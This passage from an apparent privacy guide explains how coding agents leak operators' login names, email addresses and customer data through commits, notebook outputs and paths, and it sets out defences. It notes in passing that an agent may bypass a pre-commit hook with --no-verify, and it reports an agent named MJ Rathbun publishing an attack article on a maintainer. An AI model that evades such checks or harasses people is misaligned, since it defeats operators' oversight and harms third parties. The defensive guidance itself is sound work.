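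        "0  Ines Duarte  ines.duarte@example.org    -42.5\n",  <-- customer
        "1    Piet Maas    piet.maas@example.org      0.0"     <-- customer
      ]
    }
  }]
}
```

The second cell tries to open a file that doesn't exist. Its code contains no login name, because the agent wrote `Path.home() / "clients/orders.csv"`, which works on anyone's computer. Python replaces `Path.home()` with the real folder when the cell runs, and the error message shows the result:

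```
{
  "output_type": "error",
  "ename": "FileNotFoundError",
  "evalue": "[Errno 2] No such file or directory:
             '/Users/mlind/clients/orders.csv'",               <-- login name
  "traceback": [
    "File ~/miniconda3/envs/tool/lib/python3.13/site-packages/pandas/...",
    "FileNotFoundError: [Errno 2] No such file or directory:
             '/Users/mlind/clients/orders.csv'"                <-- login name
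  ]
}
```

IPython, which runs the Python code in most notebooks, shortens the home folder to `~` in the list of calls. It doesn't change the error message, so "mlind" still appears twice.

The agent may now notice that the first cell refers to a private file, and replace `customers.csv` with `sample.csv`. This removes the reference, but the table may remain. Some editing tools clear a cell's outputs when they change its code, but the notebook format doesn't require this. If the table remains, nothing in the file shows that it came from different data, and the two customers' details stay in the notebook until someone runs the cell again, clears its output or deletes the cell.

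A search for "mlind" would find the failed cell but miss the customers. Mara can give the agent a list of her own names and addresses to search for, but she is unlikely to do that for every customer. A search for the `@` sign would find these two, but not a table with only names and balances.

### Other people's data

The earlier test for a leak, whether a trace reveals more than the operator chose to disclose, isn't enough here because Mara can't consent for Ines Duarte. Even if Mara published under her own name and didn't mind who saw her folders, the table would still expose a customer's debt. Publishing it could also breach Mara's contract with the client, and possibly data protection law.

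People who share code often don't expect data to come with it. Curated SQL's *Transmitting Printed Data in Notebooks* passes on Marc Lelijveld's warning that in Microsoft Fabric, a data-analysis service, a notebook exported as a template for colleagues can still contain printed data. The post adds that this is fairly obvious to people who have used Jupyter but may seem strange to others.

UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers and gives it to researchers without names or addresses. Scientific journals often require those researchers to publish their code. UK Biobank (2026) reports that when researchers carelessly expose participants' data, they most often do so in public code repositories.

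The organisation and its critics disagree about the harm. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote in March 2026 that only a small proportion of researchers had made this mistake and that he had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. He also cited a Guardian test in which two data points were enough to identify a participant. Collins objects that this participant had given the newspaper her health details for the purpose. Mara's table contains the customers' names, so anyone who reads it can identify them directly.

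These reports cover all kinds of files, so they don't show how much of the data was in notebooks. UK Biobank's *Repository Management Best Practices for Sensitive Data* tells researchers to clear notebook outputs before committing, even to a private repository. UK Biobank says its automated tools scan newly public repositories for participants' data within 24 hours and can examine notebooks as well as spreadsheets and code.

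### How agents save notebook outputs

An agent that writes a demonstration notebook has good reason to run it and check that every cell works. In Snowflake's *Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop*, the agent writes or edits cells, runs them, and reads the outputs before deciding what to do next. In an ordinary Jupyter editor, cell outputs become part of the open notebook, so saving the notebook saves them too.

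Claude Code works on the notebook as a file and doesn't connect to a running kernel, according to Kanaries, a company that makes data-analysis tools. To test the notebook, it would therefore need another tool or a shell command. The usual command is:

```
jupyter nbconvert --to notebook --execute --inplace demo.ipynb
```

This runs every cell and writes the outputs into `demo.ipynb`. Without `--inplace`, the command leaves the original unchanged and creates a second notebook, `demo.nbconvert.ipynb`, which `git add -A` would also stage. By default, nbconvert stops at the first error without saving the results. With `--allow-errors`, it continues and saves the traceback, as in Mara's second cell.

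Papermill, another tool for running notebooks, also records the paths of the input and output notebooks in the metadata. If the agent passes it absolute paths, the metadata will contain "mlind" even when the code prints nothing.

The agent can test the notebook without changing the copy in the repository:

```
jupyter nbconvert --to notebook --execute --output-dir /tmp demo.ipynb
```

The executed version goes into a temporary folder, where the agent can read the results and look for errors.

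*NotebookReadTool (ReadNotebook)* (2025) describes a notebook-reading tool for Claude that returns all cells with their outputs. Any customer details in those outputs would then be in the model's context, and the agent could copy them into a readme or a text cell. When summarizing a table, for example, it might naturally write "Ines Duarte has the largest unpaid balance."

A cloud agent is less likely to expose the customers, because it can't open the list unless somebody has put it in the repository or given the agent another way to reach it.

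No one seems to have counted how often agents commit executed notebooks. The tools make this easy, and an operator who asks for a working demonstration may well want the outputs included.

### Credentials in public notebooks

The most relevant measurement, from Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, concerns credentials. The security company searched thousands of public repositories over a month and found hundreds of credentials, counting only those it had confirmed were valid. Notebooks were "by far the most leak-prone file type", and the three most common kinds of credential in them were all for AI services.

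A notebook full of customers' addresses would have counted only if it also contained a working credential, so the result doesn't measure how much personal data was exposed. It also combines credentials that developers typed into their code with those that appeared in outputs, so it doesn't show how many leaks developers would have prevented by clearing the outputs. Wiz, which sells a scanner for such leaks, says it did not carry out a systematic study.

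Wiz's examples are still useful because personal data can get into outputs in the same ways. One developer loaded a key from an environment variable, as security guides recommend, but then printed the whole configuration, including the key. Wiz also found that failed cells commonly revealed how the developer's files and network were set up.

There seems to be no comparable count of login names or customer records in public notebooks. Home folders would be fairly easy to count, because their paths follow patterns such as `/Users/name/`. Many of the names wouldn't identify anyone, though. Jupyter's ready-made containers, for example, give every user the home folder `/home/jovyan`.

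### Clearing the outputs

Jupyter's editor has a menu command that clears the outputs of all cells, and the user then has to save the notebook. The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers who work with data, calls doing this by hand before every commit "extremely error-prone", since forgetting once is enough to expose the data. An agent told to clear the outputs can also miss a commit.

Wiz points out that Git's ignore rules are no substitute, because they can leave out a whole notebook but not just its outputs. A script can clear the outputs with one command, as *Strip Jupyter Notebook Output* explains:

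```
jupyter nbconvert --clear-output --inplace demo.ipynb
```

This clears the outputs from the file on Mara's disk, so she loses them too unless she has a copy. It leaves the notebook's own metadata, including any saved widget state.

nbstripout is a tool made for this job, and it removes widget state and the cells' running times as well as the outputs. The command `nbstripout --install` sets it up as a Git filter, a program that Git applies to a file's contents when it stages the file. The commit then contains the cleaned notebook, while the one on Mara's disk keeps its tables and plots. nbstripout can also run as a pre-commit hook, which Git starts just before a commit, but then it clears the notebook on her disk too.

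The notebook on disk looks the same whether or not the filter is working, so the agent should stage the notebook and then run `git show :demo.ipynb` to check the version that Git will commit.

The filter's main weakness is that cloning a repository doesn't set it up. Git leaves it out on purpose, because otherwise a stranger's repository could run programs on the computer of anyone who cloned it. A project can include a `.gitattributes` file that tells Git to use the filter for notebooks, but in a new clone Git finds no program under that name and commits the outputs without an error. A cloud agent would have this problem in every new clone unless its setup script installed the filter.

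Running `nbstripout --install --global` on a laptop covers all repositories there, including new clones, but not clones in containers or on other machines. nbstripout also has an automatic check for GitHub that fails if a notebook still has outputs. The check runs after the push, so in a public repository the outputs are already visible.

None of these methods removes names from code or text cells, or from images attached to text cells. nbstripout also keeps the list of authors and the kernel's name by default. Mara can have the filter remove both:

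```
git config filter.nbstripout.extrakeys 'metadata.authors metadata.kernelspec'
```

Clearing the current notebook doesn't change earlier commits either (see the section on removing an identity).

### Keeping the outputs that readers need

Clearing all saved outputs can defeat the purpose of a notebook. GitHub displays saved tables and plots beside the code, so visitors can see what Mara's tool does without installing it. If the agent clears them, the page shows only code, and a visitor without the customer list can't reproduce the results. In a research notebook, the outputs may be the findings.

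Mara can keep chosen outputs by tagging their cells `keep_output`, which nbstripout recognises. This is probably the best option when a notebook has a few important plots, because nbstripout removes all untagged outputs by default. But the tag applies to the cell, so if the agent later runs it on the real customer list, the filter will also keep the new table, which Mara hasn't approved. She or the agent has to recheck the tagged outputs after every run.

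nbstripout can also select outputs by type. With `--drop-output-type error stream`, it removes tracebacks, warnings and other printed text but keeps tables and plots. In Mara's notebook, this would delete her login name and leave the customers' data. The type can't show whether a table is private, since a list of customers and a list of test scores are both `execute_result` outputs.

The option `--max-size 1k` keeps only small outputs and is meant to remove large images. It protects privacy poorly because a one-line warning showing the path to Mara's home folder is small enough to stay.

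### A public copy with invented data

For a demonstration like Mara's, it is better to run the notebook on data that can be public. The agent can write a short script that creates a file of 50 invented customers with the same columns as the real list, then run every cell on that file. Readers get working code with complete tables and plots, and they can run it themselves because the data is in the repository.

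The agent has to invent the values rather than disguise the real ones. If it replaces the names but keeps each customer's town, order dates and balance, the client or a neighbour might still recognise someone. Ideally, the agent that makes the public copy never sees the real list and works only from a description of the columns. UK Biobank similarly concludes that its researchers can't publish the underlying data with their code if they have no copy of it.

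Running the public copy in a container as the user "builder" also keeps Mara's login name out of warnings and tracebacks. The agent should clear the notebook's outputs and widget state before the run. It should also reread the text cells, since running the code doesn't change them.

For one-time publication, UK Biobank suggests creating a new public repository and copying in only the clean files, without the old `.git` folder. This suits Mara if she developed the notebook with real customer data in a private repository, because the earlier versions stay private.

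A researcher who reports an effect in patients can't substitute invented data and has to publish figures from the real patients, usually totals or averages. These are safer than individual rows but can still reveal one person's data. If only one patient in a table is over 90, the average for that age group is that patient's value. Someone who knows the data has to look at each output before publication, even if an agent has already checked that the cells run without errors.

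## How separate traces are joined to identify a person

Most of the traces in Mara Lind's release reveal little until someone connects them with other public records. A login name in a file path could belong to many people, and a no-reply address leads only to an account.

Linkage means treating two records as evidence about one person because they share a value, such as a name, an email address or a login name. Two records that share no value can also be linked through a third. For example, if one commit contains the name "Jo" and an email address, and another contains the same address and the name "Joanna Berg", someone can merge them into a profile with both names. They can then add any other record with either name, which may include an employer or a second address.

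Rare values, such as "mlind-mbp", are better evidence than common ones, such as "Lind". In *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code*, Mockus (2026) scores an author entry by adding up log(N/f) for its parts, such as the surname and the email address, where N is the number of entries and f is the number that share the value. Among 100 million entries, an address that appears once scores about 18, while a surname that appears 100,000 times scores about 7.

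### A database of developers in 90 minutes

*Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* describes a program that David Knothe and Frederick Pietschmann built to show how easily a criminal could collect profiles of commit authors. The program copied public repositories and listed every author's name, email address and number of commits. If the name or email address matched an existing profile, the program merged the entry into that profile. Otherwise, it started a new one.

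In their largest run, in 2019, the researchers started with 55,000 popular GitHub repositories and kept the smallest 40%, about 22,000. Their program merged 463,130 author entries into 210,164 profiles in 89 minutes. Almost a third of these people had contributed to more than one of the repositories.

About 25,000 profiles (11.9%) contained a GitHub no-reply address. In 34.5% of those, the program also found an ordinary email address, usually because the person had used the same name with both. This share grew with the size of the search, from 8.3% when the program started from 100 repositories to 16.7% when it started from 1,000. Knothe and Pietschmann extended the trend and estimated that the share would be 53% for seven million repositories.

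These percentages probably overstate the number of people exposed. The program would have merged two strangers called John Smith, and such errors become more common as a database grows, so they could explain part of the increase. Knothe and Pietschmann don't report checking any profiles against the real people. They also counted every ordinary address as a compromised private one, although some people surely used a work address on purpose.

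### What GitHub's interfaces still provide

In 2016, someone published more than five million email addresses without needing to copy repositories, by taking them from GH Archive, an independent service that stores GitHub's public activity. GH Archive responded by replacing the part of each address before the @ sign with a hash. This hides the address from a casual reader, but the hash can still connect two commits because the same address produces the same hash.

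GitHub's activity feed now contains much less than it used to. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) announced that the feed's history would shrink from 90 days to 30 in January 2025. That October, GitHub (2025) removed commit summaries from push entries. According to GitHub's current documentation, a push entry identifies the repository, the branch and two commit hashes, but contains no author's address.

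GitHub made the later change to improve speed and told developers they could still get the removed data through its main programming interface. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commits* shows that this interface returns the name, email address and date for both author and committer. Anyone can get these details for a public repository without logging in.

The same response includes the account GitHub has matched to the address. If Mara had added her private address to graywren's account, one response could contain both `mara.lind@example.com` and "graywren". Knothe and Pietschmann's program took its author data from copied repositories, so the changes to the feed wouldn't have stopped it.

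### Matching authors across all public code

Researchers link author entries for purposes such as counting developers or finding projects that depend on one person. *A Dataset and an Approach for Identity Resolution* (2020) describes a method that compared names and email addresses across 38,362,013 entries from World of Code. It placed 15.2 million of the entries in 5.5 million groups of two or more. In a test, 99% of the pairs it linked were correct, and it found 84% of the pairs it should have linked. The researchers withheld a plain-text list of addresses because spammers could have collected it.

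The collection has since grown, and *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) covers 106.8 million entries from 5.87 billion commits. The entries that appear as authors reduce to 62.7 million developers, so about 40% of those entries are duplicates.

Simple merging fails badly at this scale. An earlier World of Code map merged 3,006,318 entries into a single "person" because they were linked by values that many strangers share, such as "root" or the placeholder `Your Name <you@example.com>`. The placeholder alone accounts for 9.1 million commits. One false link can join two large groups, and every later match makes the result worse. Agents also create such values. Mockus found "Cursor Agent" among the names that appear in at least 100 unrelated projects.

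Mockus first tried excluding the shared values, but this left 94% of the giant group in place. Scoring values by rarity didn't solve the problem either, because a rare value can also be meaningless, like the random-looking addresses that some email relays generate. Removing about 2,000 entries that linked separate communities did work. A classifier then assessed the remaining links one by one.

People had already judged 469,000 pairs of entries, mostly from one large open-source project. Mockus's new map found 70% of the true pairs, and 88% of the pairs it linked were correct. For the older map, 95% of the linked pairs were correct when the test left out the giant group, but only 52% were correct when the test included it. Mockus warns that other reports of near-perfect accuracy may have the same flaw, which is a reason to be careful with the 99% from 2020. The warning also raises doubts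 about Knothe and Pietschmann's profiles, since their program merged on any shared name or address and had none of these safeguards.

Most proposed links are correct when the entries have only a few links. Mockus examined 2.64 million proposed links in which both entries carried a GitHub account number and found that 11.4% joined different accounts. The error rate was 5.7% for entries with fewer than ten links, but 99.8% for those with 100 to 499. Some of the links counted as errors may be correct, because one person can have two accounts, for example to publish under a pseudonym.

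Evidence too weak to identify someone across GitHub can be strong within a single project. The name "Root" could belong to anybody, but in a project with only one contributor it probably belongs to that contributor. Mockus's map assigns about three million entries this way. If Mara's agent had committed to graywren's repository as `Mara Lind <mlind@mlind-mbp.local>`, the map could assign that commit to graywren, even though the two identities share no name or address.

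Mockus argues that researchers must never merge people's records using an identifier chosen for privacy, although they may later link an accidental default such as "root". Yet the map joins entries whose no-reply addresses contain the same GitHub account number, so it would probably connect "graywren" with the half-corrected commit described earlier, which paired Mara's real name with graywren's no-reply address. Other people who copy the repositories don't have to keep her name and pseudonym separate.

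### What comments add to a profile

People also reveal personal details in what they write. *Exploring User Privacy Awareness on GitHub* (Alfieri, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2024) compared the profile settings of 6,132 active users with their comments on pull requests. The researchers used a dictionary of privacy-related words to find comments that might reveal personal details, then read 2,000 long ones. At least two of the four researchers labelled each comment.

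They agreed that 147 comments (about 7%) disclosed personal information. These comments mentioned names, workplaces, locations and relatives' visits, and some included details missing from the user's profile. GitHub users can hide the activity on their profile, but anyone can still find their contributions in the histories of public repositories.

The researchers chose comments that were likely to be revealing, so the 7% isn't a rate for GitHub as a whole. They also defined personal information broadly enough to include writing in a language other than English. They treated an empty profile field as a wish for privacy, although many users may simply never have filled it in. The researchers agreed only moderately in their first labels (a kappa score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled the differences by discussion.

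Some of the disclosures resemble those of coding agents. Users had replied to GitHub's notifications by email, and their comments ended with a signature that gave their name and their company's website. They probably hadn't typed the signature for that comment.

### Mara Lind's three traces

Suppose that these records are public:

```
Recent commit:  graywren <12345678+graywren@users.noreply.github.com>
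Program file:   /Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/main.c
Old commit:     graywren <mara.lind@example.com>
```

The old commit dates from the project's first week, before Mara had set an email address for the repository. It shares the name "graywren" with the recent commit, so a matching program would merge them into one profile, which would include an address that spells out her real name.

This one commit links graywren, and all of graywren's other work, to Mara. That includes hundreds of commits whose author lines show only the pseudonym. If Mara has used the same address under her own name in public projects, those projects become part of the profile too.

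Without the old commit, the path does much less to identify graywren. It links the login name "mlind" to graywren, because graywren published the program, but that name fits Martin Lind and many others as well as Mara Lind. The path would be useful to someone who already suspects Mara, but it would give a stranger only a short word to search for.

That could change if another record connects the login name to a full name. Perhaps Mara once published coursework under her own name, and Git automatically built her email address from her login name on the laptop. The coursework never mentions graywren and is harmless alone. The path may be harmless alone too, but together they point to her.

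| Public records | What connects them | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recent commit | Nothing | The account graywren and a time zone |
| Recent commit and path | graywren published both | The login name mlind |
| Recent commit and old commit | The name graywren | Mara's private address and, through it, her real name |
| Path and coursework by `Mara Lind <mlind@mlind-mbp.local>` | The login name mlind | Probably Mara's real name |

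Mara can't be sure a trace is harmless by checking only the new release, because the record it matches may be ten years old and in somebody else's repository. Given a choice, she should deal with the old commit first (see the section on removing an identity).

### How far to trust a match

A match can be wrong because author fields are easy to forge. A stranger could write `graywren <mara.lind@example.com>` on a commit and falsely link two unrelated people. GitHub's account matching wouldn't expose the forgery, since it matches unsigned commits too. The sample response in GitHub's documentation shows an unsigned commit matched to the account "octocat".

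A valid signature is better evidence, but the checks GitHub lists compare the key and the account with the committer's address. The author line of a signed commit may therefore still name somebody else. Records can also be false by accident, as when Cursor's agent reportedly copied old co-author lines.

Common login names do little to identify a person. "Administrator" and "root" exist on many machines, and "runner" is the usual account on GitHub's own build servers. An unusual login name is more useful, but it may not be the operator's. If Mara's program includes a ready-made library, it could contain the home folder path of whoever compiled that library, and a careless reader would mistake that person for graywren.

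A commit's time zone only narrows the set of possible operators. An offset of +0200 in October fits central Europe during summer time and South Africa all year. A second commit at +0100 in January would rule out South Africa but still leave hundreds of millions of people. The time of day is weaker evidence for an agent's commits than for a person's, since an agent can work while its operator sleeps. A cloud agent's offset normally comes from the provider's machine.

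Several traces that agree are more convincing than one, provided they come from different sources. If a package's author entry and a commit's author line both contain "Mara Lind", both may have come from the same Git settings. In that case they count as one piece of evidence, because an error in the settings would appear in both.

### A lead and a false trail in malware

In *PDBlaster* (2020), analysts at the security company Security Risk Advisors searched roughly 220,000 malicious files for PDB paths (the recorded locations of debug files). They then checked whether the user names in those paths also existed on websites. This led them to active online accounts and a few full names that they attributed to malware authors.

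A computer login can be linked to a public account when someone uses the same name for both. The company doesn't explain how it confirmed that the accounts belonged to the authors, so the names are best treated as leads. A common user name could easily match an innocent person's profile.

The search also produced matches that could mislead. Some files that analysts had attributed to separate attackers contained the same or similar paths. The attackers might have shared a developer, one might have reused a program the other built, or the original attributions might have been wrong. Security Risk Advisors called the matches possible connections worth exploring, and warned that anyone can easily change or remove a path. It doesn't describe a confirmed case of a planted path.

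### The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an agent called "MJ Rathbun" proposed a change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noticed crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on the agent's GitHub profile, which suggested that it ran on software called OpenClaw but did not identify its operator.

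At first, nobody claimed responsibility for the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. This admission partly answered who was responsible, and neither report credits a trace in a commit.

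The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. According to the maintainer's report, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the operator explained that this protected the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did.

The separate accounts probably mattered more than the virtual machine, because a virtual machine alone didn't keep Balić's name off his agent's bug report. MJ Rathbun's setup left fewer values that a program could match to the operator's other work. A determined search might still identify the operator, and the companies that supplied the accounts may hold payment details or network addresses that never appear in a commit.

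There seems to be no well-documented case in which a stranger used commit fields or file paths to identify an agent's unknown operator. The nearest example is the Cursor user whose pull requests named a second GitHub account, but in that case the agent itself published the connection. Successful cases may well go unreported, since people who have lost their anonymity have good reason not to publicize the loss.

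## Checks before a commit or file is published

Mara Lind can control what information her next release adds, though she can't know which old record a stranger might connect with it. A publication check automatically inspects commits and files before they leave the machine or before the host accepts them. Because it examines the finished result, it can catch a private address whether it came from Git's settings, a linked account or the model's own command.

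### The steps of a check

**List everything that will leave.** Just before a push, Git can run a program called a pre-push hook and tell it which branches and tags it is about to send. (A tag is a fixed name for a commit, often a version number.) For the main branch, the hook can list the outgoing commits with:

```
git rev-list main --not --remotes=origin
```

This leaves out commits that the remote repository "origin" already had when the laptop last contacted it. Naming "origin" matters if Mara also pushes to a private backup, because a bare `--remotes` would also leave out commits that only the backup has, and the check would never cover them.

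Adding `--objects` also lists the files in those commits, including versions that a later commit replaces. If the agent commits a log and deletes it in the next commit, a push publishes both commits, including the log, even though the log is no longer in the project folder.

Program downloads, packages and bug reports don't pass through `git push`, so the agent has to check them separately. Making a private repository public also bypasses the hook and publishes the whole history.

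**Read the identities.** This command prints the author, committer and trailers of each outgoing commit:

```
git log main --not --remotes=origin \
  --format='%an <%ae>%n%cn <%ce>%n%(trailers)'
```

A tag can also contain the name and address of the person who created it, so the check has to read those too.

**Compare them with an approved list.** Mara's list could be two lines long:

```
graywren <12345678+graywren@users.noreply.github.com>
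Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The check should compare the name and address as a pair. A sample hook from Aident AI compares only the addresses, so it would accept the half-corrected commit that put "Mara Lind" beside graywren's no-reply address. The *Runbook* for the software project PrivaCI says its script accepts any GitHub no-reply address and any address at the organisation's own domain. This serves the script's purpose of keeping contributors' personal mailboxes out of the history, but it would also accept the no-reply address of an account in Mara's real name.

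**To search the files for private strings**, Mara uses her second list, which contains "mlind", "Mara Lind" and "mara.lind". Short strings work best if they are distinctive. Searching for "mlind" also finds her home folder and the laptop's name, and "mara.lind" finds her email address even in a web link that replaces the @ sign with `%40`. Someone with the login name "sam" would have to search for `/Users/sam` instead, because "sam" would flag every file containing "same".

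The check has to unpack archives first, then search each file in the encodings that programs use. In Python, with a file's contents in `data`, the core of the search is:

```
for text in ["mlind", "Mara Lind", "mara.lind"]:
    for encoding in ["utf-8", "utf-16-le"]:
        if text.lower().encode(encoding) in data.lower():
            print("Private text found in", filename)
```

Searching in the second encoding finds the two-byte text in .NET programs. Base64 needs decoding before the search. Notebooks use it for images, and some source maps use it for their contents. "mlind" on its own becomes `bWxpbmQ=` in Base64, but the letters change with the word's position in the file, so searching for that text isn't enough.

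The approved list can go in the repository because it contains only public identities. The list of private strings should be kept outside the repository, because committing it would publish the strings it is meant to protect. If possible, the agent shouldn't be able to read that list either, since reading it would put Mara's private address in the agent's context.

A check that finds personal information can block publication, rewrite the content or ask what to do. Blocking is the safest default, especially when the agent works overnight and nobody is there to answer. Aident AI's hook prints a general message without repeating the rejected address, which keeps the address out of the agent's context and any saved log. Rewriting suits simple substitutions, such as replacing a home folder with `~` in a text log, but the agent should rebuild a compiled program with path remapping instead. If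 the right answer depends on what Mara wants to disclose, the check should ask Mara, not the agent.

### The check on Mara Lind's release

Suppose the agent has two unpushed commits, a compiled program and the demonstration notebook. One commit and the readme contain `lindm@example.net`, an address that Mara used as a student and forgot to put on her private list.

| Where | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
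| First commit | "Mara Lind" with graywren's no-reply address | Caught by the approved list |
| Second commit | "graywren" with `lindm@example.net` | Caught by the approved list |
| Log added in the first commit and deleted in the second | `/Users/mlind/projects/tool` | Caught by the string search |
| Program | `/Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/main.c` | Caught by the string search |
| Notebook, failed cell | `/Users/mlind/clients/orders.csv` | Caught by the string search |
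| Notebook, table | Two customers' names, addresses and balances | Missed |
| Readme | `lindm@example.net` | Missed |

The approved list is the stronger check because it rejects everything Mara hasn't chosen, including the address she forgot to put on the private list.

The check can also search files for anything that looks like an email address and flag those that aren't on the approved list. That would catch the address in the readme and both customers' addresses. For a table without email addresses, the check could search for each name in `customers.csv`, provided Mara has marked that file as private.

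The commits are easy to repair because nobody else has them yet. After correcting the Git settings, the agent can run `git reset --soft origin/main` and commit again. This replaces both commits with a single new one under the current identity, so the deleted log never leaves the laptop. The agent then rebuilds the program, clears the notebook's outputs and runs the whole check again, because the repairs may have created new files.

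The check doesn't find the commit made under `graywren <mara.lind@example.com>` in the project's first week, because that commit is already public and so isn't in the outgoing list.

### What a trained detector can add

A trained detector is a model that marks personal data it has never seen before, such as a customer's name. It is most needed for names. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested two ways of finding personal data in the payment requests that AI agents send. Fixed patterns found nearly all email addresses and card numbers with no false alarms, but they found no names. A language-processing model found 55% of the names. It relied on sentence grammar, and many of the names were in web addresses, which have none. File paths and table cells would probably cause the same difficulty.

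The most relevant recent test is *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026). It tested 35 detectors and general language models on 200 hand-labelled documents, including code, data files, logs and terminal sessions. For code, the models were supposed to remove passwords and keys and avoid revealing who the contributors were.

Their score divides the private items that a model covers by the number of private items plus penalties for false alarms and badly placed edges. In a simple case, a model that covers eight of ten private items and also marks four harmless words scores 8/14, or 0.57. These are the average scores of four models:

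| Model | Code | Data files | Logs | Terminal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's privacy filter | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gretel's GLiNER detector | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

OpenAI's small filter did best on code but worst of these four on logs, where agents are especially likely to leave paths and host names. Newer general models may well do better than the two in the table.

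The scores are a rough guide at best. They come from only 16 code samples and 17 logs, all generated by language models because real public examples rarely contained anything sensitive. The scores also combine access keys with names and addresses, so they don't show how many of the customers' names a detector would find in Mara's notebook.

For other kinds of text, there are separate scores for each type of personal data. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluated the same filter on 32 test sets, including medical and financial text. The filter averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. In most areas, it found 70% to 85% of the personal data, but only 31% to 54% of what it flagged was correct. No recent test seems to break down scores this way for source code.

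Earlier work did address source code. BigCode, a project that trained an open model on public code, paid 1,399 people to mark personal data in 12,000 files. They found 22,950 items, according to *StarCoder* (2023). *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports that a detector trained on this data reached an F1 score of 90%, which combines the share of items found with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector did better than fixed patterns, especially for secret keys. The 90% figure isn't comparable with the scores in the table, and Brynjólfsson and colleagues warn that detectors tend to do best on their own developers' tests.

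BigCode's labels also separated confidential data from placeholders and from names in licence headers, which authors usually put there on purpose. A publication check has to make the same distinction, and a detector can't always do so from the text. In a separate part of their study, Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to mark private details in ordinary documents. The participants marked 89% of the items that the researchers considered always private, but only 48% of those whose privacy depended on the situation. Some people marked nearly all of the items in this second group, while others marked hardly any.

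Mara should therefore treat a detector's findings as possible problems to check, and let only the exact lists block a push automatically. A detector is most useful on notebook outputs and other files that may contain data about strangers. It should run on her laptop if possible, since sending the notebook to an online model would disclose the customers' details to another company. OpenAI's filter can be downloaded and is probably small enough to run there.

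### Where the check can run

Mara can put controls in several places, from the agent's instructions to the code host.

| Place | How the agent could get past it | Does it act before publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | By not following them | Yes |
| Fixed environment variables | With `--author` or new values for one command | Yes |
| Local hook | With `--no-verify`, or by changing the hook | Yes |
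| Build server | By editing the check, if it is in the repository | Not if the repository is public |
| Code host | Only with administrator rights | It depends on the host |

A control that the agent can change or bypass is weaker because it depends on the behaviour it is supposed to check. If a hook rejects a commit while the agent is trying to finish a release, the agent may add `--no-verify` without malice, as an ordinary way to fix an error. It is unclear how often agents do this, but the frequency matters less when they can't change or bypass the control.

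In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt gives agents a rules file with instructions to set four variables, for the author's and committer's names and email addresses, each time they commit. Poehnelt expects agents to follow the file for all Git work, but if an agent omits the variables even once, Git uses the operator's own settings for that commit. The agent also has to put the variables on the same command line as `git commit` or export them first, or the shell won't pass them to Git.

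The software that starts the agent can set the environment variables itself. Mux, a program for running coding agents, stores them with the project and supplies them whenever the agent uses Git there. This would have stopped the Claude Code error reported in July, because the variables override `git -c`, but it doesn't affect trailers or files.

A local hook can inspect more. Aident AI's hook runs before each commit and checks the author and committer that Git is about to record, so it would also have caught the July command. At that point Git hasn't read the commit message, so the hook can't check the trailers. A pre-push hook can read the finished commits, including their messages and files, so it is better suited to the full check. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks, so both kinds work only in copies where someone has installed them.

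PrivaCI runs its script on its build server after every push to the main branch. The script checks the author, committer and co-author lines in all of that branch's history, so it can catch a mistake in an earlier commit even if the latest one is clean. By then the commits are already on the host, and a private address on another branch can stay there unchecked. *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar check that scans pull requests for names, addresses and phone numbers and holds back any with a finding until someone has reviewed it. In a public project, visitors can read the pull request while it waits.

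A private repository solves the timing problem. The agent pushes there, a server checks the result, and only the server has the credentials to push to the public repository. The check has to stay where the agent can't edit it. On a single laptop, Mara can do much the same by running the agent in a container without graywren's credentials, then checking and pushing the result herself from outside. This is probably worth the time for someone whose pseudonym matters, although Poehnelt, who calls a sealed-off environment like this the "proper" approach, jokes that nobody has time for it.

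### GitHub's block on exposed addresses

GitHub offers every user a free check called "Block command line pushes that expose my email". When GitHub introduced it in 2017, the company said it would reject any push that didn't use the no-reply address, and turned the check on by default for people who newly made their address private.

GitHub has a setting that checks the author's email address on only "the most recent commit" in a push, according to its *Blocking command line pushes that expose your personal email address*. GitHub blocks the push if that address is a private one belonging to the user's GitHub account. Aident AI described the same limit in 2026, and GitHub's documentation still listed the setting in April of that year.

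Because the check covers only the newest commit, Mara's agent should be able to push ten commits even if the first nine contain her private address, as long as the tenth is clean. If GitHub rejects a push and the agent only corrects the Git settings and adds a clean commit, the next push should also go through, with the bad commit still in it. To keep the address from being published, the agent has to replace the bad commit before pushing again.

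The documentation mentions only the author's address, so Mara shouldn't rely on the block to check the committer, the trailers or the contents of files. GitHub also can't recognise an address that isn't on the account. If Mara registered graywren with a separate mailbox, GitHub won't block `mara.lind@example.com`. Adding that address to the account would fill this gap, but GitHub would then credit graywren with any commit that uses it, which is the link she wants to avoid.

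The setting is still worth turning on. It takes a minute to enable, the agent can't switch it off with a Git option, and it catches the common case of a single new commit made with old global settings.

### Rules that a project sets on its host

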